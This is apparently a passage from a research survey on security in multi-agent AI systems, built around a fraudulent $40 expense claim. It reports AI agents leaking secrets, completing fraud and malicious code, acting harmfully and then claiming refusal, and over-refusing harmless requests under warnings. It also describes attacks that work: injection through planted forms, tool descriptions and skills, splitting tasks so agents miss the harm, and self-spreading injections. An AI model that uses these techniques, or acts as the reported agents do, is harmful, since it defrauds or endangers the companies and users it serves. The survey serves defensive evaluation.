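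The paradox in the title is that trust is supposed to make collaboration both more successful and less safe. The evidence that it makes collaboration more successful is weak. For Llama 3 8B, the paper reports task success rates of 5%, 22% and 71%, identical to the model's over-exposure rates, so they aren't separate evidence of a benefit.

It is also unclear how well this experiment measures trust in a peer agent. In one scenario, the custodian plays the manager of a gold company whose warehouse is on fire, and an employee asks for the door code to help save the gold. Under the prompt, nobody but the manager may know the code, and the manager trusts this employee either very much or not at all, depending on the version. Agents play both parts, but the custodian's instructions describe the employee as a person. A custodian that gives the code to the trusted employee may be making a reasonable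 choice between two instructions, but the strict measure still counts this as over-exposure.

Xu and colleagues also say their trust setting adjusts how strictly the custodian refuses and how much detail it gives, which comes close to building the result into the treatment. The safest reading is that a model discloses more when its instructions tell it to trust the person asking. This matters to a developer who writes "trust the orchestrator" in the payment agent's prompt, but we can't infer from it how much the payment agent would trust the orchestrator without that sentence.

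The researchers tried two defences, neither of which came close to eliminating over-exposure. Splitting secrets among several custodians reduced DeepSeek's over-exposure from 50% to 39% at high trust, but raised it from 12% to 21% at low trust. A guardian agent that checked disclosures reduced the high-trust rate to 40% and the low-trust rate to 10%.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose to calculate trust from an agent's record and withdraw permissions when it falls. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, and each failure counts ω times as much as a pass, its long-run trust score is

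*T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

If each failure counts three times, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13. The full scheme combines five such scores, for qualities such as factual reliability and adherence to a role, so that good conduct can't compensate for a collapse in reliability. Nipu and colleagues prove that the scheme stops certain compromised agents from keeping dangerous permissions. They confirm the mathematics in simulation but did not test the scheme on language models.

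The proof assumes that each check gives useful information about the agent, which is hard to meet in inter-agent injection. Our reader agent may have summarised 5,000 expense forms accurately, and its summary of the planted form may be accurate too, since the form does state that a manager approved the claim. The agent would therefore have an excellent trust score when it passed on the false approval.

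### What tests on newer models add

*The Dark Side of LLMs* and Triedman and colleagues' experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier. More recent work on parts of the same question doesn't support a general rule that models favour other AIs.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. In one experiment they rewrote each request so that the sender identified itself as an AI agent, with as few other changes as possible. For requests that would shift power, this roughly doubled the odds of refusal. Among the requests where the answer changed, 71% to 76% changed towards refusing the agent. The odds of refusal also rose by 43% for control requests that had nothing to do with power, so part of the reluctance to help agents was not specific to power. For the power requests, the increase in refusals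 was larger in more capable models.

If models simply deferred to other AIs, we would expect the opposite result. But the agent in *PowerBench* was a stranger writing to a general assistant, and the models had no tools and had their reasoning switched off. The payment agent's developers told it to work with the orchestrator as a colleague. Models could be suspicious of unknown agents and still trust known ones too much.

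El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, found a difference in the other direction when they measured leaks of personal data. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same records and privacy policy, and changed the description of the recipient. In plain text, the models leaked data in 83.3% of cases when the recipient was described as a human and 94.8% when it was described as an AI agent. These rates are high because the scenarios were deliberately difficult; in ordinary ones, the models leaked data 12% of the time.

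A follow-up test on GPT-4o added a human software engineer as a recipient. The model leaked an average of 4.2 data fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was small enough to be chance, so the model may have leaked more because the setting was technical, whether or not the recipient was an AI.

When the researchers required answers in JSON, a structured data format, the gap almost vanished, with average leak rates of 82.6% to humans and 83.1% to agents. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked about 10 percentage points more often to agents, while Llama 3.3 70B leaked about 10 points less often to them. Changing the message format therefore may not protect a company's data.

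A sender's rank may matter more than whether it is an AI. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations? (2026)* reports that agents complied with another agent's unsafe requests more often when they had the lower status. Both parties were always agents, so the difference can't come from a preference for AI over people. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, and another model judged the answers, so this is weaker evidence about agents that control money.

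In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules? (2026)*, authorisation from a manager sharply reduced agents' compliance with rules. When a board policy put cost first, five models followed the rules only 0% to 4% of the time, whatever the fine for breaking them. The false message in our $40 claim contains a manager's approval, so if the payment agent complies, it might be deferring to the orchestrator or to that manager.

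The evidence that models defer to peers is better on questions of fact. *Epistemic Context Learning (2026)* found that models relied too heavily on peers' opinions, even when those opinions were wrong or contradicted what the models already knew. The models also made poor use of information about how reliable each peer had been. That could lead an orchestrator to believe a false statement that a claim has approval, but it does not show that the payment agent would carry out a request it would otherwise recognise as harmful.

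### Deference, lost context or routine work

These explanations predict different things, so we can compare them with the evidence.

If agents defer to other agents as peers, changing only the sender's label should change what they do. *PowerBench* comes close to this test and finds more refusal. The work on data leaks finds more disclosure, but its results can't separate the effect of an agent sender from that of an engineer. Trials that add explicit identity cues have also given mixed results. The evidence that agents defer to rank is better, so I think it is misleading to say that models have a special weakness for other AIs. An orchestrator gets its authority from its place in the system, and a human supervisor in the same place might get much the same response.

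If lost context is the cause, an agent should refuse more often when it can see where the request came from. The Crew AI logs fit this explanation well, because the coding agent's warnings never reached the orchestrator. However, nine of the 17 models in the third version of *The Dark Side of LLMs* ran malware from a document with no other agent in between. Sending the payment agent the original expense form would let it check the claim, but would also expose the agent to the planted line.

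If agents comply merely because a request looks like routine work, a single agent should also behave less safely when it has tools and a job to do. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety? (2026)* found this with some scientific agent software. The researchers sent the same harmful requests to models alone and inside the software, and counted a request as successful if any of three attempts worked. For GPT-5.2, the success rate was 2% alone, 20% inside ChemToolAgent and 24% inside Biomni. No peer made the request, so trust between agents can't explain the increase. The effect depends on the software, since another system, STELLA, produced no increase with any of the four models tested.

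*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) shows that the phrasing of a request can affect how safely a model with tools behaves. Kim wrote requests in Korean for 52 pairs of harmful and benign goals, each phrased in six ways. Three Qwen3 models gave no unsafe responses without tools, but when they had tools, their rate of safety violations depended on the phrasing, and urgent requests produced the most violations in all three. Experiments on trust between agents therefore need to keep the wording fixed as well as the goal. If one agent rewrites a request before passing it on, the effect of a change in tone could be mistaken for an effect of trust.

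Routine appearance can't explain all the results in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, because the agents in the user test also had a terminal and a technical job, and ten of the 17 models still refused. More complied in the peer test. The new job description, the rewritten request and the peer's status are all plausible causes, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

A better experiment on the expense system would vary these causes separately. The testers would send the payment agent the same request labelled as coming from the employee, the orchestrator or an unknown outside agent. They would run each version with and without the original form, and with a system prompt that either describes payments from the orchestrator as routine or doesn't mention them. At 100 trials for each of the 12 conditions, the test would take 1,200 runs, which even a small company could afford, and no real money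 would be involved. The test should also include honest claims.

If changing only the label changed the result, that would be evidence of deference. If adding the form helped, lost context would be part of the problem. If changing the system prompt had an effect, that would suggest the way developers describe the job matters. These causes may well combine, and they need not involve a false statement. When an orchestrator splits a harmful task into pieces, each agent can receive a truthful request that looks harmless.

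## Experiments on how the division of work changes what agents refuse

A manager who asks an expense system to invent a receipt for a dinner that never took place and pay the claim is asking for fraud. A single agent that read the request would probably refuse. In a team, one agent might type a restaurant's name into a template and another might enter the sum, without either having read the request.

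*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model's trained refusals hold up when several copies of it share the work. The attacker is a malicious user who states the harmful task openly, and nobody plants text or takes over an agent. Because the study doesn't test injection by a peer, its rates aren't comparable with those for requests from peer agents.

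### Thirteen arrangements and four outcomes

The baseline is one agent with every tool. Six arrangements use a star layout, in which an orchestrator passes work to one executor or to several specialists that can't talk to each other. Two have no orchestrator: a chain, in which agents work in a fixed order, and a mesh, in which any agent can hand work to any other. The remaining four give agents in the star or the mesh more memory, either of their own earlier reasoning or of everything the group has done.

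Hagag and colleagues ran these experiments in a web browser (100 harmful tasks, such as phishing and fraud), on a desktop computer (44 harmful tasks) and in a programming environment (160 requests for malicious code). They also ran 42 to 50 ordinary tasks in each setting. The agents' prompts contained no safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

Each harmful task ended in one of four ways:

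- **Refusal at planning:** the system declined before it delegated or did anything.
- **Refusal at execution:** an agent declined after work had been handed out.
- **Partial harm:** the agents took at least one harmful action but didn't reach the goal.
- **Completed harm:** they reached it.

Other models judged the outcomes. The researchers corrected the errors they found, then rechecked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of those scores. They corrected these too, but the logs they didn't recheck may contain errors at a similar rate, so differences of a few points mean little.

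### GPT-4o in the browser

| Arrangement | Refused at planning | Refused at execution | Partial harm | Completed harm | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 39 of 42 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, loose plan | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 35 of 42 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 90% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 39 of 42 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one action at a time | 82% | 4% | 11% | 3% | 39 of 42 |
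| Orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 40 of 42 |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 43% | 5% | 25% | 27% | 41 of 42 |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 41 of 42 |

When GPT-4o's work was split between an orchestrator and a single executor working from a loose plan, refusals at the planning stage rose from 75% with one agent to 94%, and completed harm fell from 10% to 5%. The rise in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in completed harm could be.

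Specialists had the opposite effect. With two specialists, refusal at planning dropped to 40% and completed harm reached 38%. The differences between two, three and four specialists are small and may be noise.

The two-specialist team completed 40 of the 42 ordinary tasks and the single agent completed 39, so a developer who tested only ordinary work would have had no warning of the team's greater vulnerability. Hagag and colleagues describe the specialist teams as more capable as well as more vulnerable. A lead of one or two tasks is weak evidence that the teams were more capable, but they did no worse than the single agent.

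The single agent let 25 harmful tasks past planning and completed 10 of them. The two-specialist team let 60 past and completed 38, compared with the 24 it would have completed at the single agent's rate. So the orchestrator refused less often, and the tasks it let through were also more likely to succeed. The specialists refused only two of the 60.

### How splitting a task hides its purpose

The specialists rarely refused because they saw only the orchestrator's latest instruction. The software opened a fresh conversation each time the orchestrator called a specialist, so the specialist never saw the user's request unless the orchestrator copied it in. In the expense system, a specialist told to enter $40 in the amount field would see the same instruction whether the dinner was real or invented, so it couldn't refuse the fraudulent claim without also refusing honest ones.

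This doesn't explain why the orchestrator, which read the whole request, still refused much less often when it had specialists to direct. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, offer a possible reason, which is that an orchestrator is more likely to notice what a job is when it has to describe all of it. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. The users' requests are innocent, and the danger comes from what the agent finds, such as a phishing site. In one experiment they limited how much work an orchestrator could hand over at a time. Across 80 tasks, it refused five when it delegated in very small steps and 15 when it had to hand over the whole job as one instruction.

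But small steps can't fully explain the browser results. When GPT-4o directed a single executor one action at a time, it still refused 82% of tasks at planning. Something about directing a team of specialists made the difference, perhaps the wording of the orchestrator's prompt, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of lost context on a single agent. They took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had consistently refused alone but had failed to refuse as the operator in a two-agent system. They then gave Sonnet, working alone, either the user's original request or the full list of subtasks that the orchestrator had written. Harmful outcomes rose from 27.9% with the request to 79.1% with the list. No other agent was present, so trust in a peer can't have caused the increase. The list left out the purpose of the request, and the model couldn't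 recover it. When the researchers asked the model to infer the user's request from the list and then used its answer as the instruction, the rate was 86.1%.

Those 43 tasks exaggerate the effect because they were chosen for showing a difference between the two systems. Across all 300 tasks, the rate of harmful outcomes rose from 73.0% for Sonnet alone to 92.7% when GPT-5 directed it, and to about 91% when Sonnet filled both roles.

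Context can also be lost when a sub-agent reports back to the orchestrator. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, answer questions from a folder that contained forged records with visible warning signs. When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the folder itself, it gave the forger's answer in one of 180 runs. When a sub-agent running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the folder and reported back, Opus 5 gave that answer in 75 of 180 runs.

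The sub-agent's report kept the warning sign in 96 runs and left it out in 84. Opus 5 went wrong in 21 of the runs where the report kept it (22%) and 54 of the runs where it didn't (64%). This suggests that the missing warning caused many of these errors, but the researchers didn't control what the reports included, and leaving the warning out made no clear difference with another kind of forgery.

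Delegation to an equally strong model caused no errors in 180 runs, so a weak reader seems to be a bigger problem than delegation itself. But a strong reader can also fail. Opus 5, working alone, accepted one type of forgery in 175 of 180 runs after the researchers removed the warning signs from it. The study concerns false evidence rather than refusal, because nobody asked the agents to do anything harmful. Its results are still a reason to hesitate before running the expense system's reader agent on the cheapest model available.

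### Code and desktop results

In the programming environment, every way of dividing the work among an orchestrator and other agents increased completed harm. Working alone, GPT-4o wrote the malicious code 9.4% of the time. The rate rose to 14.4% with a single executor on a loose plan and 25.6% with two specialists. A judge read the code without running it, so "completed" means the code appeared to do what the request described.

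The executing agents refused a much larger share of tasks than they did in the browser. With three specialists, refusal at planning fell from 84.4% to 13.8%, but agents later refused 38.8% of all tasks, or 45% of those that had got past planning. In the browser, the three-specialist team refused 5 of 57 tasks at that stage. A likely reason is that the purpose of a function is easier to recognize than the purpose of a mouse click.

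Specialists also made the system worse at ordinary programming tasks. It completed 38% to 48% of them with specialists and 58% without. Testing ordinary work would therefore have given a company some reason to avoid that design.

The desktop results are much weaker evidence. GPT-4o completed one of 50 ordinary tasks when working alone and none in any team. An agent that can't do ordinary work will usually fail at harmful work too, so a low rate of completed harm may reflect incompetence rather than caution. Hagag and colleagues note that the harmful tasks were often simpler than the ordinary ones, which explains why the agents completed any. Teams in the star layouts completed between one and four of the 44 harmful tasks. The refusals are somewhat more informative, since an agent can refuse a task without being able to operate a desktop. The refusal rate at the planning stage stayed between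 64% and 75% in the star layouts.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 completed 42% of ordinary desktop tasks but only five of the 44 harmful ones. When an orchestrator divided the work, the number of harmful tasks completed ranged from three to seven. The four-specialist team completed the fewest, but its success rate on ordinary tasks had also fallen by about half.

### Communication layout and shared memory

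Here are GPT-4o's rates of completed harm with four specialists in each layout:

| Layout | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the most dangerous layout in the browser but the least dangerous of the team layouts for code. In the code chain, work passed from design to coding, review and testing. Hagag and colleagues think a malicious request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. They suggest that the mesh did well in the browser because its agents could see the whole goal. If so, layout matters largely because it determines which agents read the request. The browser mesh also completed the fewest ordinary tasks, 34 of 42.

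Shared memory mostly did not reduce completed harm, although it should if missing context is the problem. When every agent in the browser star could see the group's full history, completed harm went from 31% to 33%. In the star for code, it rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. Only the mesh for code improved steadily, from 20.6% to 15.0%. Hagag and colleagues say the desktop shows the clearest harm from shared memory, but in the desktop mesh the count rose only from six tasks to eight.

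The shared history consisted of actions, observations and reasoning. If it left out the user's own words, the result fits what Ding and colleagues found, since a model may be unable to infer a task's purpose even from a complete list of its steps. The one clear benefit of shared memory was that it raised the number of ordinary tasks the browser mesh completed to 41 of 42, with little change in completed harm.

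Results were also mixed in an earlier comparison. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in five team designs on four sets of harmful tasks. Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator, completed 83.7% of the risky-code tasks, compared with 62.5% for a single agent. But it completed 29% of a set of openly harmful requests, compared with 57.3% for the single agent.

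Magentic-One's team of agents refused 30% of the harmful web tasks, while a single agent that saw each task in full refused only 20%. This seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' explanation that the team's web agent missed the harm because it received only small instructions. In their logs, orchestrators also passed work to another agent after the first had refused it, though this happened in less than 5% of runs.

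### Differences between models

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five other models. The table gives completed harm.

| Model | One agent | One executor, loose plan | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 29% | 42% |

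The first three models barely changed. Qwen3-VL became more dangerous even with a single executor, so not every model improves in that arrangement as GPT-4o did. The effect of layout also varied. For Llama 70B, the mesh was about as bad as the star, and adding shared memory to the star raised the rate of completed harm from 35% to 45%. GPT-5.4 completed no malicious code tasks under an orchestrator, however the work was divided, and completed two of 160 in the chain.

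GPT-5.4 was less robust than its near-zero rates of completed harm suggest. With one executor and a detailed plan, its refusals at the planning stage in the browser fell from 93% to 61%, and partial harm rose from 3% to 25%. Completed harm was only 3%, so a study that measured nothing else would have missed most of the change. Partial harm matters because an agent that fails to complete a fraud may still have sent someone a fake invoice.

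Most of GPT-5.4's good results also come from an orchestrator that reads the whole request and refuses it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), six of seven agents, including ones running GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of harmful tasks presented whole, but only 6% to 17% when the parts arrived separately. These agents worked alone rather than in teams, but each was in much the same position as a specialist that never sees the whole request. Better refusal training has helped orchestrators far more than specialists.

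### What protection costs in cooperation

One response is to make every agent more suspicious. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the downsides of doing this. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message meant to make the group destroy equipment. Unlike the open requests in Hagag and colleagues' study, this attack spreads from peer to peer. They tested two kinds of protection. One was a warning in the agents' instructions, and the other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the spread.

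Cooperation was measured separately, by asking agents to do odd but harmless things. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Protection | Attack failed | Agent accepted harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both the passive and the active warning stopped the attack in all 36 runs, but the active one cut acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. Finance departments see many odd but harmless requests, such as a claim for 300 rubber ducks for a trade fair, and a payment agent that refused five out of six of them would soon be replaced. GPT-3.5 was less safe with the warnings, as the share of attacks that failed fell from 86.1% to 72.2% with the passive warning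 and 66.7% with the active one.

The active vaccine seemed to barely reduce cooperation between agents, but this result calls for some caution. The attackers used 12 fixed messages and didn't adapt to the defence. Peigné and colleagues also point out that willingness to follow strange requests is only a rough proxy for how well agents work together, and they didn't measure whether the vaccinated agents completed their chemistry work.

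*ORBIT* (2026) has newer figures, for GPT-5.4 in a star layout. One defence kept untrusted tool results away from the model with authority and gave it another model's summary instead. This cut attack success to zero, though the baseline was only about 3%. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 80.8%, but the sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference. A paired comparison on software repairs showed a clearer loss of 9.2 percentage points, which occurred because the summaries left out information that the model with authority needed.

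Filters between agents avoid that drawback, since they can leave the messages they pass unchanged. But a filter that checks one message at a time can classify every message correctly and still miss an attack whose parts are harmless alone, like the one Arif and colleagues built. Catching such an attack requires checking more than one message at a time, for example with a monitor that covers the whole system.

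## Tests with automated attackers: how well trained models and filters hold

The attackers in Peigné and colleagues' simulated laboratory had 12 messages and sent them whether or not they worked. A real attacker whose first message fails will usually write another. Testers imitate this with an automated attacker, a program that writes an attack, runs it on the target, checks the result and tries again. A language model usually writes the attacks.

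Suppose a company tests the expense system with 50 prepared forms, and none of them gets the $40 paid. The fixed test ends there, with an attack success rate of zero, but an automated attacker can still learn from the failures. The reader agent ignored the planted line on one form, while on another it repeated the false approval and the orchestrator asked for proof. The second form got further, so the attacker works on that one next.

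Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, measured how much this kind of feedback helps an attacker. Their program, TrajRed, scores each attempt by how far the agent got through the series of tool calls needed to achieve the attacker's goal. They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work such as banking, travel planning and workplace messaging. In the messaging tasks, TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the strongest competing automatic method. A company that tests its agents with a weak search will therefore underestimate how often attacks can succeed.

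TrajRed uses information that most outside attackers lack, so a company that attacks its own system has an advantage over them. Zhu and Yang assume that the testers know which tool calls the attack needs and can watch each one. The employee in our example sees only whether the $40 arrives, and a stranger who plants text on a web page may never find out whether an agent read it.

### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

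*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested automated attacks on a much wider range of work. The researchers built more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including finance, law, medicine and customer service. The environments copy products such as Gmail, PayPal, Slack and Salesforce, along with the tools those products offer to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Agents can send money or delete files there without real consequences, and testers can reset everything to an exact starting state to repeat an attack.

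The benchmark has 2,806 ordinary tasks and 3,876 attacks. In 1,998 of the attacks, the user is honest and a third party has planted something for the agent to read. In the other 1,878, the user is the attacker, sometimes with the help of planted text.

Each attack comes with its own program that inspects the environment afterwards. If the goal was an unauthorised payment, the program checks the simulated PayPal for it. Agents running on OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it, so a judge who read only the final answer could have counted a refusal. Chen and colleagues suspect that these frameworks encourage the model to request several actions at once, which leaves it no chance to think about the first before the second takes effect.

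When the harm consists of words, a test can't confirm it by checking something like a bank balance. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which ran automated jailbreaks against three Anthropic models, instead had a panel of five models re-judge every apparent success and required four to agree. This is a reasonable substitute, but less clear-cut.

Chen and colleagues' automated attacker developed attacks over up to ten rounds against a stand-in system, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework. Human specialists then chose from the attacks that worked, and the researchers replayed the chosen attacks, unchanged, against eight other combinations of framework and model.

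| Framework and model | Planted text, all domains | Planted text, finance | Malicious user | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 15.5% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 7.1% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 33.6% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 26.2% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 35.9% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
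| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 40.4% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 60.0% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both kinds of attack. Its figures support this for attacks by malicious users, but OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 did better against planted text. GPT-OSS-120B's fairly low attack success rates are not evidence of robustness, since it completed barely a third of the ordinary tasks and often failed at the harmful ones because it lacked the ability.

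Chen and colleagues also say that agents were harder to fool in environments that handle money, but this wasn't true of every model. Claude Code did better in finance than it did overall, failing on 7.1% of the finance attacks. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in finance than overall, so a finance department can't assume that its agent will be harder to fool.

A simple refusal test would have missed nearly all of this. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the same malicious goals in plain words, almost all the agents refused, and the success rate was close to zero.

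The rates in the table cover only attacks that had already worked on at least one agent, so 17.7% means that about one in six attacks proven on a stand-in also worked on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. Selecting attacks this way makes the rates higher than they would be for the attacker's first drafts. But the attacker adapted its attacks only to the stand-in, not to the eight combinations in the final test, and ten rounds against GPT-5.5 itself would probably have produced attacks that work better on it.

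The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion about software design. With GPT-5.2 as the model, replacing OpenAI's framework with OpenClaw cut the success rate of attacks through planted text from 46.7% to 35.6%, and of attacks by malicious users from 58.8% to 38.6%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by two percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for most of the agents, robustness depends more on the software around the model than on the model itself. That may be right, but the automated attacker had developed its attacks on OpenAI's framework, so part of the drop could be because they were less suited to OpenClaw. Repeating the comparison with attacks developed on OpenClaw would show how much.

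Success rates also depended on where the attack text was planted. Against Gemini 3 Pro, attacks placed in the environment, such as in an email or a document, succeeded 26.7% of the time, while attacks in tool descriptions succeeded 63.4% of the time. For Claude Code the figures were 19.7% and 31.4%. Attacks hidden in skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for a type of job, succeeded 83.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, though the percentages for skills could be based on as few as 18 attacks. Chen and colleagues think agents treat an email as coming from outside and a tool description as part of their own equipment.

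The attacker could not plant text in messages from peer agents. This leaves open whether a payment agent treats an orchestrator's request more like an email or more like its own equipment. The second is more plausible, because the payment agent gets its task from that request.

### What developers report

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The examples below are from 2026, as relayed by press reports and reviewers.

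| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards off | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards on | The same | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Agent Red Teaming (ART), 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
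| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attack | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average per attack | 2.87% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. They are the most informative in the table because they cover the same test with one attempt and with many, and with the safeguards on and off. The same model had an attack success rate of 0% in a coding setting. Opus 4.6 could therefore appear to resist prompt injection completely or less than half the time, depending on whether the agent writes code or clicks on screens.

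The two Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the best evidence of progress, since the test and the number of attempts stayed the same. The Decoder reports both, along with 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. It also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but it would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2% even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, and attackers don't choose their scenarios at random.

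*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, reports that the model's attack success rate on ART stayed near zero even after 100 attempts, while Opus 4.6 failed about 18% of the time on the first attempt. The later Mythos 5 has a higher rate, after fewer attempts, on the benchmark that The Decoder describes. This is probably because the test is harder, not because the model is worse, so these percentages mean little unless the test is named.

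Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, maintains ART with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This makes the benchmark more independent than a developer's tests of its own models, but not entirely independent. *Gray Swan*, from the same set of notes, records that the company and Anthropic worked together to correct grading problems in the benchmark. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to help debug the software that was evaluating it. Both facts are good reasons for a buyer to run its own test, though neither means the results are wrong.

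OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in the test of conflicting instructions and 97.13% in the test of indirect injection, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report citing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

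Sol's failure rate on OpenAI's indirect test fell by about a quarter between the two versions, if OpenAI kept the test the same. The failure rate for Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, rose from 2.94% to 4.20%.

These models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both appeared in November. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This claim makes both Google's model and PromptArmor's product look good, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

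None of these figures is specific to messages from peer agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended engagement with messages from external agents, but places it under alignment, several chapters away from prompt injection. That separation makes sense for a developer that wants to know why its model misbehaved. A finance department would want the two together, since a message its payment agent receives from another agent can also be a planted instruction.

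The closest thing to a test of spread is work by OpenAI's red team, the staff who attack its models. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that in simulated environments the team found injections that made GPT agents pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into their email replies, files and Slack posts. Cross relies on another company's account of this work. For an injection to spread, the next agent must also obey the copy it reads. In the terms of the *Agent Smith* model, the finding shows that the infection rate can be above zero, but not that it exceeds twice the recovery rate.

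### From one attempt to a hundred

By the formula for repeated independent attempts, a 1% success rate per attempt becomes about 63% over 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the result either better or worse for the defender.

A test that allows one attempt per system can give the same average success rate for two situations that differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose 100 companies each have their own expense system, and an attacker tries a planted line 100 times at each. If the line always works at one company and never at the other 99, the average success rate is 1% and one company ends up paying. If each attempt instead has an independent 1% chance of working at any company, the average is still 1%, but about 63 companies end up paying.

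The results for Opus 4.6 lie between these extremes. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's chance of having succeeded at least once would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt and near certainty long before the 200th. In fact, it reached only 78.6% within 200 attempts. Both figures would fit a simple pattern in which each attempt has a 23% chance of success in about 79% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. If something like this is true, the safeguards helped most by making more of the scenarios unbreakable.

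For the same reason, a short test doesn't give a reliable long-run rate. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts would rise to about 13% after 100 if the attempts were independent. It could stay close to 2% if the attacks that work do so early, or go well above 13% if the attacker learns.

The formula doesn't account for attackers who learn from each failure and so have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Attackers can also learn from each other. Once somebody publishes a text that works, the next person can start from it instead of searching from scratch.

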